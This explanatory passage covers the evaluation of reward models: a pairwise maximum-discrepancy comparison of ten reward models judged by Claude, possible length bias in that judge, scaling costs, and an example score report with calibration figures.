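Random pairs are an expensive way to compare good reward models, which agree on most of them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for the pairs on which two models differ most. They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them to reduce the chance of contamination, and collected five answers to each. Ten reward models scored all the answers, and the team rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For models A and B and a pair of answers, the disagreement is:

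$$D = \bigl|\,[s_A(1)-s_A(2)] - [s_B(1)-s_B(2)]\,\bigr|$$

If reward model A scores the first answer 0.6 higher than the second, and reward model B scores it 0.3 lower, D is 0.9. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, the team kept the ten answer pairs with the largest D and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which answer was better. A reward model got a point when it agreed with Claude and the other model didn't. This took 450 judgments, while judging every pair of answers would have taken 10,000.

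The results differ sharply from RewardBench 2. Here are eight of the ten models:

| Reward model | Agreement with Claude on selected pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, version 0.1 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 66.5 |
| Skywork 8B, version 0.1 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 78.4 |
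| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The new 8B Skywork model, the best on RewardBench 2, comes last. When it strongly disagreed with another reward model about a pair, Claude usually agreed with the other model. Claude agrees with only one of the two models in each disagreement, so the average over all ten models is about 50% however good they are. The new model's score therefore doesn't mean that it gets three quarters of ordinary pairs wrong.

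Luo and colleagues take the result as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how robust the new model is. They may be right, but the result depends heavily on the judge, Claude, which was prompted to reward depth and insight as well as accuracy, clarity and conciseness. In one example about a lemming jumping off a cliff, Claude preferred the more comprehensive answer, while a Skywork model preferred the shorter one. On RM-Bench, the older 27B Skywork model strongly prefers elaborate answers, and the new 8B model does so less. The comparison may therefore partly favor models with this bias, which RM-Bench was built to expose.

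Luo and colleagues checked Claude's judgments against people's. On 200 selected pairs, Claude agreed with the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other judges agreed almost as often. A quirk of Claude's is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but people can also prefer longer answers. Repeating the comparison with answers of equal length, or on questions with checkable answers, would help to show whether length explains the result.

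The ranking was stable across five runs, and five answer pairs per pairing gave nearly the same order as 100. But the number of judgments rises with the square of the number of models. Twenty reward models would need 1,900 judgments, and adding one model to a group of ten would need another 100. A model's result also depends on its opponents, so results from different groups aren't comparable.

Hand-picked disagreements can't show how often a reward model is right in use, or whether its confidence is calibrated. A random sample of disagreements can at least measure the difference between two models. Suppose A and B choose differently on 600 of the company's 5,000 unlabelled pairs, or 12%. People label 200 of those 600 at random and side with A on 60%. A's overall lead is then:

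$$12\% \times (60\% - 40\%) = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

The margin is about 1.6 points. Labelling 200 pairs chosen at random from all 5,000 would give a margin of nearly 5.

### What a score report should contain

Fiedler recommends reporting how an evaluation corrected for the judge's errors, whether the compared models shared that correction, and what each confidence interval covers. For a reward model, a useful report also needs details of the data and of how the developers chose the scorer. The company's report might look like this:

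| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scorer and use | Reward model version 3, choosing between two answers |
| Prompts | 800 customer questions from September, drawn at random |
| Source of answers | The chatbot version released on 1 September |
| Labels | Support staff who couldn't see the scores; two people agreed on 88% of the pairs both labelled |
| Accuracy on 400 test pairs | 69% ± 5 overall; billing 76% ± 6; troubleshooting 62% ± 7 |
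| Confidence before correction | 84% on average in both domains |
| Correction | Temperature of 2.2, fitted on 400 other pairs |
| Confidence after correction | 70% on average in both domains |
| Selection | Best of three reward models, compared on the fitting set |
| Overlap with training data | None found for these prompts; training data only partly public |
| Next test | When the chatbot or the reward model changes |

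If a judge had supplied the labels, the report would also need to give q₁ and q₀ for each reward model, with their margins. For a public benchmark, it should include a contamination-adjusted score and the results of an overlap check, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recommends.

The example also shows that a single overall figure can hide errors in individual domains. After correction, the average confidence of 70% is close to the overall accuracy of 69%, but confidence is 8 points too high on troubleshooting and 6 points too low on billing. The company could fit a separate temperature for each domain on the original fitting pairs. It would then need new labels to check those temperatures, because it has already used the test set to find the problem.
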